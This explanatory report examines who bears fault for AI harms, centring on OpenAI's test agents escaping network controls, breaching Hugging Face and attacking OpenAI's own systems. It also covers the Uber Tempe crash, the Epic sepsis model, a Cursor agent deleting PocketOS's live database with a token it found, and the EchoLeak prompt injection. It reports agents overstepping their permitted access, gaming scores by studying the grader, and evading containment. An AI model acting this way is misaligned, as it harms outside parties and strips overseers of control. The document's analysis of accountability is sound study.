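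OpenAI responded much more strongly on 5 July. It took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and warned the company that makes the server's software. After the rebuild, three early attempts to reach outside addresses failed, so the repairs seemed to be working. The tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again. They later got past OpenAI's network controls through a different, previously unknown flaw.

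OpenAI had clear warning that its agents would search for security holes and use them, though it could not have fixed this flaw because it did not know about it. In the language of the 9/11 inquiries, it had strategic warning but no tactical warning. It could have kept the tests off until it had a separate barrier between the server and the internet. The company now requires several independent barriers and says that such basic security principles remain as important as ever, so using more than one barrier was not a new idea.

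OpenAI also says that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the importance of the message board. Its on-call staff had identified the board nine days earlier, but that information apparently had not reached the leaders. They still have less excuse than this suggests, because they were dealing with a compromised server that was a gateway for their most capable hacking agents, and they could have asked what the agents had been doing with it.

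There was no alert to ignore during the break-in itself, so the fault lay in the monitoring. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI was already monitoring its internal coding agents this way but had focused less on research and testing. It had a practical precaution and had not applied it where it was needed. The same was true of the UK AI Security Institute, which already used strict network controls in its other tests.

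The claim about the new monitoring deserves some caution, because OpenAI refined its searches for this kind of misconduct after learning what had happened. Another alert might not have helped, since staff received one on 27 June and let the test continue. A new rule may matter more, because it requires staff who receive a serious alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under that rule, the on-call staff in June would have had to justify continuing the test.

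The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the hacking tests at 17:37. In between, agents stole more credentials and gained deeper access to OpenAI's own systems. A delay of five and a half hours may be reasonable when the cause of an alert is unknown at first. But OpenAI had no quick way to stop all tests of a given kind, and it has since begun building one.

People senior to the staff who handled the alerts may also be responsible. Not For Private Gain (2026), which tracks the agreements OpenAI made with state attorneys general when it restructured, argues that the nonprofit controlling the company must be accountable for safety decisions like these. To judge the nonprofit's directors, an investigator would need to know what they heard before 19 July and what escalation rules they had approved.

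Nguyen and colleagues add that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. If OpenAI fired them for that reason, it was not open to unwelcome claims, and other staff would have learned to keep quiet. But the dismissals would help explain the decisions made from May to July only if the researchers had raised their concerns by then, or if staff already expected to be fired for speaking up.

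### Had the model crossed OpenAI's own limit?

The highest level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety plan is "critical." In July, Fortune (2026) asked whether the models in the incident had reached it. One expert thought they had, on a plain reading, because they had worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. OpenAI did not answer directly and promised a technical report. In that report, it describes the flaws in detail but does not say whether the models had reached the critical level.

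The definition makes the answer hard to check. To count as critical, a model must be able to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the incident does not clearly show that the model could. Recording a threshold in advance helps only if outsiders can tell when a model has crossed it. If OpenAI's staff believed that the research model was near the critical level, the July decision to resume the tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over a server looks considerably worse.

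### Misaligned models or management decisions?

OpenAI attributes the incident to misaligned behaviour, meaning that the models pursued goals that conflicted with what their developer intended. It says this behaviour arose from a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": some of the test's tasks may have been impossible, the models kept trying for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assigned work. OpenAI believes the models were cheating to get a better score, a common problem in training that it had not fully eliminated.

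The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, also gave misalignment a central place. Its September 2026 brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, treats the incident as a warning that capable agents may pursue goals of their own. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that three conditions for losing control had all come together that summer: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it.

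Nguyen and colleagues, who also wrote a Princeton report on "AI model hazards", object to this emphasis. They see ordinary failures of safeguards for which a company can be held accountable, and argue that calling the agents "rogue" draws attention away from the people who chose the tests, set the limits and kept the tests running. They also worry that investigators who begin with the model's behaviour will end up helping the company defend itself, because strange behaviour by a machine sounds unforeseeable.

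Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) go further in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, arguing that the system did not fail technically. In their account, OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, left them no legitimate way to reach it and enforced few limits, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They also warn against treating a model's stated reasons as a record of human-like intentions.

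The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and its critics disagree less than their language suggests. The panel called overlooked cybersecurity practices the "immediate lesson", though it considered the models' behaviour the more serious concern. In its brief, as quoted by Tucker and colleagues, it attributes the agents' conduct to "deliberate corporate choices" about training, testing and access. The critics mostly dispute the panel's emphasis and remedies. They want investigators to concentrate on corporate liability, while the panel gives more attention to whether safeguards will still work on more capable agents.

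### What would separate the two explanations?

Some of the evidence would come from experiments, like the UK AI Security Institute's replays, that run different models in the same environment and the same model in a better environment.

In preliminary experiments by OpenAI, adding the instructions and software that accompany its public products could reduce the models' tendency to attack computer systems outside the task by a factor of more than 100. This supports the critics, because it suggests that management's decision to test without those protections made a large difference. But a hundredfold reduction might not have prevented the attack. About 700 agents took part. With the same reduction, about seven would still have joined in, and one agent could post a discovery for all the others to use.

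The choice of tasks also mattered. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. The test's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible. If they told OpenAI before July, the company had another warning and could have removed the doubtful tasks or given agents a way to report that they were stuck.

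Other evidence points to the models themselves as a cause. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, told Axios that after finding answers, the agents kept coordinating and began studying the system that would score them. Impossible tasks explain why an agent would look for answers elsewhere, but they don't fully explain why it would study the scoring system once it had them. Cotra thought focusing only on containment was a "losing battle" because future agents with the same motivations would be better at finding holes.

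The role of any one model is harder to judge. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that about 95% of the agents ran on the unreleased research model. That figure means little unless we know how many agents in the tests ran on each model. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the break-in, and a third OpenAI model attacked the company's own systems on 19 July. The behaviour was therefore not limited to one model, though OpenAI had trained all three.

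Tucker and colleagues' argument implies that almost any capable agent would have done the same in those conditions. The UK AI Security Institute's replays are evidence against this. Claude Mythos 5 always continued its attack unless told not to, while Claude Opus 5.5 never continued from the same point. Although the replays were of a different incident and Opus 5.5 may have recognised the test, the result suggests that training can meaningfully change what an agent does in a badly designed environment.

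Experiments can't show whether managers acted reasonably. For that, an investigator needs the on-call notes from 27 June, the messages in which staff approved the restart on 7 July, and any earlier warnings about the research model. OpenAI's technical report describes the decisions but gives few of the reasons for them. The outside investigators focused on the models and did not assess the company's safeguards or response.

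### Can both explanations be right?

Both explanations can be true. As in the UK AI Security Institute's test, the attack required both a model that would target outsiders and an environment that allowed it to.

The two causes also seem to have reinforced each other. OpenAI found that some models had earned rewards during training by exploiting flaws in their environments, and that this behaviour became more common over part of a training run that contributed to the main research model. That model had also trained while the message board and the route to the internet were open. By not acting on the warning of 26 May, OpenAI therefore left a security hole open and may also have let training strengthen the model's tendency to use it.

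OpenAI trained the models and ran the tests, so it cannot blame another party for the models' misalignment. The misalignment might still reduce OpenAI's fault if the behaviour was unforeseeable. That defence is plausible for the agents' first attempts to communicate in May, but much weaker by 7 July, when staff had seen agents use the message board, reach the internet and take over a server. At that point, evidence that the models were prone to such behaviour counts against OpenAI, because it gave the company more reason to keep the tests off.

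Nguyen and colleagues are right that an investigator should begin with the decisions, but they overstate their case when they write that there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. OpenAI did stop the agents once it tried, but by then they had repeatedly got past its barriers, including once after a repair. The panel defines loss of control as an inability to reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system, and OpenAI failed to constrain its agents reliably in early July.

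The distinction matters most for deciding what to fix. If OpenAI changed only its training, the next model might misbehave in some new way with the same weak barriers in place. Stronger barriers alone would have to hold against agents that kept looking for a way through. OpenAI says it is changing both, along with its rules for responding to alerts.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. The case thus relies on evidence of both misaligned behaviour and bad management.

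California accuses OpenAI of unfair and unlawful business practices, including deceiving the public about its safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state also argues that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance because it endangers the public and critical infrastructure. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

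The deception claim also requires comparing OpenAI's statements with the evidence. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. The state could show that this was misleading even if nobody could have predicted the attack on Hugging Face. It would need the exact wording and date of each statement, because an assurance that OpenAI honestly believed in April might have been indefensible after 5 July.

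The complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped, but ignoring a sign and missing it are different mistakes. The on-call staff investigated the alert of 27 June and decided to let the test continue. During the break-in, OpenAI seems to have missed what was happening altogether. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also groups the two mistakes together, describing signs that the company "missed and failed to act on". A court may not need to separate them to find the company liable, but an inquiry does, because better monitoring would not fix a habit of dismissing alerts.

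The state also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number undermines the company's description of the incident as rare, but how damaging it is depends on what OpenAI counted as a loss of control and when it learned of the cases. If it found most of them in its review after the break-in, they show how common the problem was but not what staff knew when they resumed the tests. If it knew of many of them by early July, the decision to resume is much harder to defend.

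The court has not yet ruled on these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. Similar problems at other companies might help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry. But if the labs had recognised the problem before July, OpenAI had more reason to stop the test when its staff saw the warning signs.

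## When does the fault lie with the deployer?

OpenAI trained, tested and ran its own agents, so the warnings it missed never had to reach another organisation. But most deployers use a system that someone else built and learn about its limits mainly from the developer. Their fault depends on what the developer told them and what they did with the system afterwards.

The hospital that gives its nurses a chatbot could be in any of four situations.

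| Situation | Example | Who is usually at fault |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer ignored a clear warning | The hospital drops the pharmacist's check that the developer required | Deployer |
| The deployer had no adequate warning | The instructions leave out a known danger to children | Developer, unless the deployer had another reason to know |
| The deployer changed the system or its use | The hospital connects the chatbot to a machine that dispenses drugs | Deployer, unless the developer should have foreseen the change and warned against it |
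| The deployer did not check the system locally | The hospital never tries it on the drugs its own wards use | Deployer, if an affordable check would probably have found the problem |

*Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, gives reasons for holding both developers and deployers accountable. Developers know things about the model that others don't, but the harm also depends on where and how a deployer uses it. The agency wanted developers to explain the intended uses to deployers, and deployers to report back on what happened in practice.

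### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own experimental driving system and put an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Uber was therefore both the developer and the deployer of that system.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). The software's classification of her switched among vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. After each change, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path. It also could not predict that a pedestrian would cross away from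 a crosswalk.

The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, to allow for false alarms and to let the operator take over. After that second, the car could not stop in time, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if that would only make a crash less severe. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it.

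The NTSB ranked the causes in three levels:

- **Probable cause:** the operator failed to watch the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her.
- **Contributing factors:** Uber assessed risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and did too little about "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.
- **Further factors:** Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's transportation department did not oversee the testing adequately.

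The NTSB ranked the causes of Uber's 2018 autonomous-car crash, but it does not assign fault or blame, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. The press often ignores this distinction, as in the Insurance Journal headline *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). In the same article, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority. The operator's lapse immediately preceded the crash, but that does not make it the worst conduct in the chain.

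The operator knew that Uber banned phone use while the car was moving, but she ignored the rule. Uber, in turn, knew that other operators were breaking it. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators using phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Every car had a camera facing the operator, yet supervisors rarely checked the footage unless someone had reported a problem. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's footage. In autumn 2017, Uber also stopped putting a second person in each car. It said that a new tablet had made the work simpler and that using one operator let it run more cars.

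Uber had also removed a safeguard. Volvo's emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but Uber switched it off during automated driving because the two systems' radars might interfere. Volvo's simulations suggested that a car with this braking on might have avoided Herzberg or hit her more slowly, and tests by Thatcham Research, a British research centre, supported this. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and left Volvo's braking on. Volvo is not responsible for the missing safeguard, because Uber disabled it.

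The counterfactual test therefore implicates both the operator and Uber. The NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and Volvo's automatic braking might have done the same even if the operator wasn't watching the road. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber criminally, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

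### Does the nearest person absorb the blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operators of automated systems often take the blame for failures, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both cases, public accounts focused on the operators' mistakes, although the design of the equipment had made those mistakes more likely.

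Elish's objection fits part of the Uber case. People are bad at watching a machine that seldom fails, and the operator had completed the same trip 73 times, as the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, noted in a separate statement. Uber relied on her attention as the main protection against errors it expected its software to make. It then removed the colleague who might have noticed she wasn't watching.

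But Landsberg counted 23 glances at the phone in the three minutes before the crash, so her attention did not simply drift. She could have obeyed the rule against phone use, and she bears most of the blame for breaking it.

An investigator can allow for Elish's point by asking whether the person involved could have prevented the harm by following the rules, and whether a typical person doing that job for months would have kept following them. If a typical person would not have, whoever designed the job shares the fault. For example, a hospital could not excuse itself by telling nurses to verify every chatbot answer if it gave them no time to do so.

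### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a US company that supplies hospitals with patient-record software, developed a model that repeatedly scored each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had given customers figures of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model's area under the curve, a measure of accuracy. This is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

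In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. They measured an area under the ROC curve of 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model would have flagged 18% of all stays and missed 67% of those with sepsis. Of the stays it flagged, 12% involved sepsis.

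Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. Tuning the threshold would not have helped much, because it doesn't change how well the model distinguishes patients with sepsis from those without. With an area under the ROC curve of 0.63, the hospital would have had to flag more than 60% of patients without sepsis to catch 80% of sepsis cases. Retraining the model on local records might improve its accuracy in telling the two groups apart, but that is a much bigger job for the hospital.

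Later work mostly supported the criticism. Lyons and colleagues found in 2023 that the model's accuracy varied considerably across nine hospitals in one network. In 2024 Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, found that its predictions were little better than chance when made before doctors had ordered a blood test for infection. The model was apparently picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Epic had released a revised version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

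How a hospital uses a model can matter as much as the model's accuracy score. The original model helped in one US emergency department, where a randomised trial found that patients received antibiotics sooner when its alerts went to both doctors and pharmacists.

Before Wong and colleagues published their study in June 2021, a hospital that relied on Epic's figures had a reasonable excuse, particularly if it was small and employed no statisticians. Epic could find out far more easily how the model performed at other hospitals. A large teaching hospital had less excuse even then, because it already kept the records that Michigan's researchers needed for their study. After June 2021, any hospital that kept using the original model without a local check was ignoring a published warning. To establish that the model injured a particular patient, an investigator would also need to know what the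 doctors would have done without it.

### When is a warning good enough?

Courts have long experience deciding whether a maker warned its customers properly. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of US law, treats a product as defective if the maker left out reasonable instructions or warnings that could have reduced a foreseeable risk. Courts look at what a warning contains, how clear and forceful it is, and who will read it. A warning does not excuse a dangerous design if the maker could reasonably have built a safer one.

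Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI and Consumer Rights in India* that India's Consumer Protection Act also makes inadequate instructions a ground for liability. They think the Act's broad definitions could cover everyone who builds or supplies an AI system, but the Act gives courts no method for dividing responsibility among them.

Makers also have to consider foreseeable misuse. Diana Levine, a musician, lost an arm to gangrene after a clinician injected the anti-nausea drug Phenergan in a way that let it reach an artery. The label described this danger but did not tell clinicians to avoid the riskier method of injection. The manufacturer, Wyeth, blamed the clinician. A jury found that the warning was inadequate and that the clinician's actions did not break the causal link between the inadequate warning and the injury. The US Supreme Court let the verdict stand in *Wyeth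 v. Levine* (2009). An AI developer is in a similar position if it knows its customers routinely skip a safety check and its instructions only mention the danger.

Under the learned intermediary rule, a prescription drug company generally meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor, and does not also have to warn the patient. The doctor knows the patient, can weigh the risks and controls access to the drug. If the warning was inadequate, the rule does not protect the company, but in many courts the patient must then show that a better warning would have changed the doctor's decision. This is much the same as asking whether a recipient would have acted on a correct report.

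The rule has exceptions where the doctor plays little part. Under the *Restatement*, a company must warn patients directly if it has reason to know that doctors will not be able to reduce the risk, as in some mass vaccination programmes. In 1999 New Jersey's highest court refused to let companies rely fully on the rule for drugs they had advertised directly to patients.

The rule fits some uses of AI quite well. If a developer tells a hospital how often its diagnostic tool is wrong, and a doctor examines the patient before acting on the result, the doctor stands between the developer and the patient. But the manager who buys the system may receive the accuracy figures while the doctor sees only an alert. The developer has then warned someone who cannot judge the individual case, and the hospital has to pass the warning on to the doctor.

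The rule fits badly in several other settings. Nobody stands between a consumer chatbot and its user. A company can deploy an AI agent without the training or licence that a doctor needs to prescribe a drug, and the agent may act before anyone can review its actions. A developer may also update a model after the deployer has studied its limits, so the old warning may no longer be reliable. In these cases the developer has a stronger duty to warn the user directly or to build in a limit that works even if nobody reads a warning.

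### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car rental businesses manage their bookings. The agent, a product of the software company Cursor, ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS stored the database with Railway, a hosting company.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the founder, Crane, recounts that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login details. It found a token (a digital key for giving Railway commands) in an unrelated file and used the token to delete a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live data and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds. Crane's most recent other usable backup was three months old, and on Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from his customers, who had no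 record of the bookings.

Crane wrote his account about a day after the deletion and blamed Cursor and Railway. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The lasting harm was therefore much smaller than Crane had feared, though the deletion did disrupt his customers.

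Railway let one command delete a live database immediately. Crane complained that the company gave every token full power and had no way to restrict it. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but he concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make this choice obvious. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Crane wanted a token only for managing web addresses, and none of the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists is limited to one type of task. A token restricted to the live environment might still have allowed the deletion.

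Railway's design is harder to defend. Anyone who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a program sending the same command had no such period. Railway already knew of a suitable precaution and had not applied it where programs could do the most damage. It has since extended the undo period to programs. If it had done so earlier, PocketOS could have undone the deletion, whatever the agent did.

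**Cursor** had given mixed messages. Its documentation page *Agent Security*, online by October 2025, said that its agents needed a user's approval for each command by default. It advised users to review every command and avoid the "Run Everything" setting. But Crane quotes other Cursor documentation that promoted "Destructive Guardrails" as able to stop commands that could destroy live systems. US courts have sometimes held that heavy promotion can undermine an otherwise adequate warning, and a customer who read both pages could reasonably have felt safer than *Agent Security* justified.

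Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab mentions which approval setting PocketOS used, and the answer could change who was at fault:

- If an employee approved the deletion command, PocketOS made the immediate mistake.
- If PocketOS had turned approvals off, it had disregarded Cursor's advice.
- If approvals were on and the command ran without one, Cursor's safeguard failed.

PocketOS also made mistakes. It left a powerful token where the agent could read it, although Crane says he didn't know how powerful it was. It also kept no recent copy of its data outside Railway, even though Railway had documented that wiping a volume deleted all its backups. Crane calls this information "buried", which bears on whether Railway warned customers adequately. But a company whose customers depend on its data should find out where its backups are, and a separate daily copy would have cost little.

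Anthropic had published a warning about similar behavior. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, it reported more "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings", though not enough to affect its decision to release the model. A separate Anthropic report described the model taking risky actions without permission and aggressively acquiring authentication tokens during internal use, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. A small rental software company is unlikely to read such reports, but Cursor builds its business on these models and could fairly be expected to read them. Cursor was the nearest thing to a learned intermediary, so an investigator should ask what it did with the information and whether it told customers to keep tokens away from the agent.

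Crane relied heavily on what he called the agent's confession, in which it wrote that it had guessed and had broken every rule. A model's later explanation of an action is weak evidence of why it acted. The text also quotes a rule against destructive "git commands", which manage versions of code. The rule did not mention databases, though a careful programmer would apply the same caution to them. Restricting the token would have been much more reliable than adding a sentence to the agent's instructions.

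Kumar and colleagues ask whether the AI company, the maker of the coding tool or the company that gave the agent access should be liable for the deletion. They leave out Railway, although changing its design would have been the surest way to prevent the loss. An inquiry that considers only the organisations that build or use AI may overlook an important cause.

### Who tests the finished system?

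Cursor's agent combines Claude Opus 4.6 with instructions, tools, permissions and software that turns the model's text into commands. Testing the model alone may reveal little about how the agent behaves.

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, measured how much the software around a model can matter. They had a very small language model look for security flaws they had planted in a short program. With a full set of supporting software, the system found every flaw. When they removed the parts they had built by hand, the model could not demonstrate any of the flaws and pointed to only a few of the faulty lines. They had refined the software on the same flaws, so the perfect score does not show how well the system would do on others, and conventional tools handled most of the task. Still, the gap between the two results is good evidence that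 an evaluator who tested only the model would have badly misjudged the system. The paper also cites research on a much stronger model, whose success rate on a set of tasks ranged from about 20% to 80% depending on the software around it.

A developer cannot test every combination that its customers might build. Riegler and colleagues therefore argue that whoever controls a system and can foresee what it will do should have to assess it. This is often the company that assembles the software around the model. The developer would still have to explain the conditions under which it tested the model, so that others know what remains unchecked. On this view, a deployer that gives a model new tools and relies on the developer's old test results has changed the system and failed to check it. A deployer that bought a finished agent, as PocketOS did, has a better excuse because it could reasonably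 expect the seller to have tested the combination.

### The deployer's duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act turns several of these ideas into legal duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used to hire people or decide who receives public benefits. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that are concise, complete, correct and clear. They must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that could make it dangerous. Under Article 14, the provider must also design the system so that people can oversee it effectively and stop it.

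Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data suits the system's purpose. It must also monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a serious risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

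A deployer can also take on the provider's duties under Article 25 of the EU AI Act if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then normally help by handing over information and technical access. Riegler and colleagues doubt that Article 25 covers a company that builds software around a general-purpose model. The European Commission's guidance treats someone who modifies such a model as its provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power that went into the original training, and adding software uses none.

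Most of these duties do not apply yet. They start in December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and in August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and toys. The Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Investigators examining a deployer's conduct today can use Article 26 as a guide to good practice, but they can't find the deployer in breach of duties that don't apply yet. Coding is not one of the uses in Annex III, so a company like PocketOS would usually have few duties under these articles even after 2027.

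The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies sooner, to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, is liable as its manufacturer. A company that, like Uber, switched off a car's emergency braking and added its own driving system could find it hard to shift responsibility back to the carmaker.

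The AI Act's oversight rules also partly answer Elish. Under Article 26, the employee a deployer names to oversee a system must have training and the authority to stop it. Article 14 requires the provider to help overseers stay aware of their tendency to trust a machine too much. If an overseer missed an error because they had to check hundreds of outputs in an hour, an investigator should look first at who set that workload.

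## What evidence do investigators need, and can they get it?

A single log entry could show whether a PocketOS employee approved the command that deleted the company's database. Investigators of other AI harms also depend on such records, but the companies involved usually own the ones that would show whether the evaluator, the developer or the deployer made the mistake.

### Records that separate the three faults

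Investigators need to know what the system did and what people knew about it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) deals mainly with the system. It divides the causes of an agent's failure into system factors (how the developer trained and built it), contextual factors (its task, tools and information) and cognitive errors (what it overlooked, misunderstood, decided badly or carried out badly). For each group, it lists the records that would reveal those causes, including activity logs, change logs and details of the agent's tools.

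Investigators can use those records to explain why an agent acted as it did, but they need records of decisions to learn whether a manager ignored a test report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists deployment decision records, board minutes and incident logs among the documents that outside evaluators could ask to see. The table combines the two lists and adds drafts and reading records, which the Senate's Iraq inquiry often lacked.

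| Record | Hypothesis it tests | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Test plan, raw results and transcripts | The evaluator missed a danger or claimed more than its results supported | Evaluator |
| Drafts of the test report, with comments | Someone softened a finding, perhaps because the developer asked | Evaluator and developer |
| Final report and its delivery date | The evaluator's warning was too vague or too late | Evaluator and developer |
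| Records of who received and opened the report | The warning never reached anyone with power over the release | Developer |
| Release minutes and any threshold recorded beforehand | Managers knew of the danger and released the model anyway | Developer |
| Every version of the instructions to deployers | The developer left out or blurred a limit it knew about | Developer and deployer |
| Model version, settings and change log | The system that caused the harm was not the one the evaluator tested | Developer and deployer |
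| Activity logs, including human approvals | The deployer ignored the instructions or removed a safeguard | Deployer, sometimes developer |
| Earlier warnings and the responses to them | The recipient would have ignored even a clear warning | Developer and deployer |

These records are most useful in combination. Suppose the final report on the hospital's chatbot calls its advice on children's doses "generally reliable", but the raw results contain dangerous answers to 6 questions in 100. An investigator who had only these two records would blame the evaluator alone. But if an earlier draft gave the figure of 6 in 100, and the developer's product manager had written "can we make this more positive?" beside it, the developer shares the fault.

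Some records are weaker evidence than they look. Software can show that a manager opened a report, but not that the manager understood it. A reply from the manager asking about a detail in it, such as children's doses, would be much better evidence. An inquiry may later blame the people who write release minutes, so brief minutes that mention no objections don't prove that nobody objected.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant Copilot, shows how little an outsider can establish without internal records. In 2025 researchers found that an email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues, who use the case as an example, could not tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for its user's request or had identified them as coming from elsewhere and followed them anyway. To find out, an investigator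 would need the email, the assistant's intermediate reasoning and the documentation of its defences.

### What the public record leaves out

Most public databases of AI incidents rely on news reports and voluntary submissions, so they rarely contain any of these records. They often don't even identify the organisations involved. Allmendinger and colleagues drew their 1,901 incidents from a set of 9,001 and labelled each incident's deployer, provider and "upstream provider", the supplier of the component that failed, such as a general-purpose model inside another company's product. Their paper does not report how often they could identify each of the three.

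It does report that no provider or deployer was named in 1,706 (45%) of the 3,828 incidents involving malicious use. The rate is probably lower for other kinds of incident, because fraudsters have more reason to hide than companies do. The 1,901 incidents can't provide an overall rate either, because they include only cases where the researchers had already identified a provider or deployer that files reports with the US securities regulator.

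Upstream suppliers are even harder to study this way. Counting them added only 53 incidents to the 1,901. Suppliers may be involved more often than this suggests, because news reports may not mention whose model is inside a product, and the sample left out companies that did not file with the regulator, such as OpenAI. Companies seldom volunteer the missing information. They reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%) in their own filings.

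Investigators also need dates to establish whether a warning came before or after a decision. The records included a starting date for the harm in only 4,276 of the 9,001 incidents. Where Allmendinger and colleagues could compare that date with the one in the database, the database date was typically 117 days later.

Logs may be deleted before investigators ask for them. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers arrange for no storage. Keeping logs longer increases the risk to privacy, because they contain people's private conversations. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping full logs for a limited period, extending it when an incident needs investigation, and setting a longer period from the start where an agent can spend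 money or use someone's accounts. Incident reports could contain redacted logs, with the full versions available to investigators on request.

### Six days at OpenAI

The inquiry into the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face shows what outsiders can learn when a company gives them access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually frank about the conditions. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between late July and mid-August. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

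OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The period excluded the first warning on 26 May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, what their reasoning was, whether they hid their actions, how they collaborated and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed.

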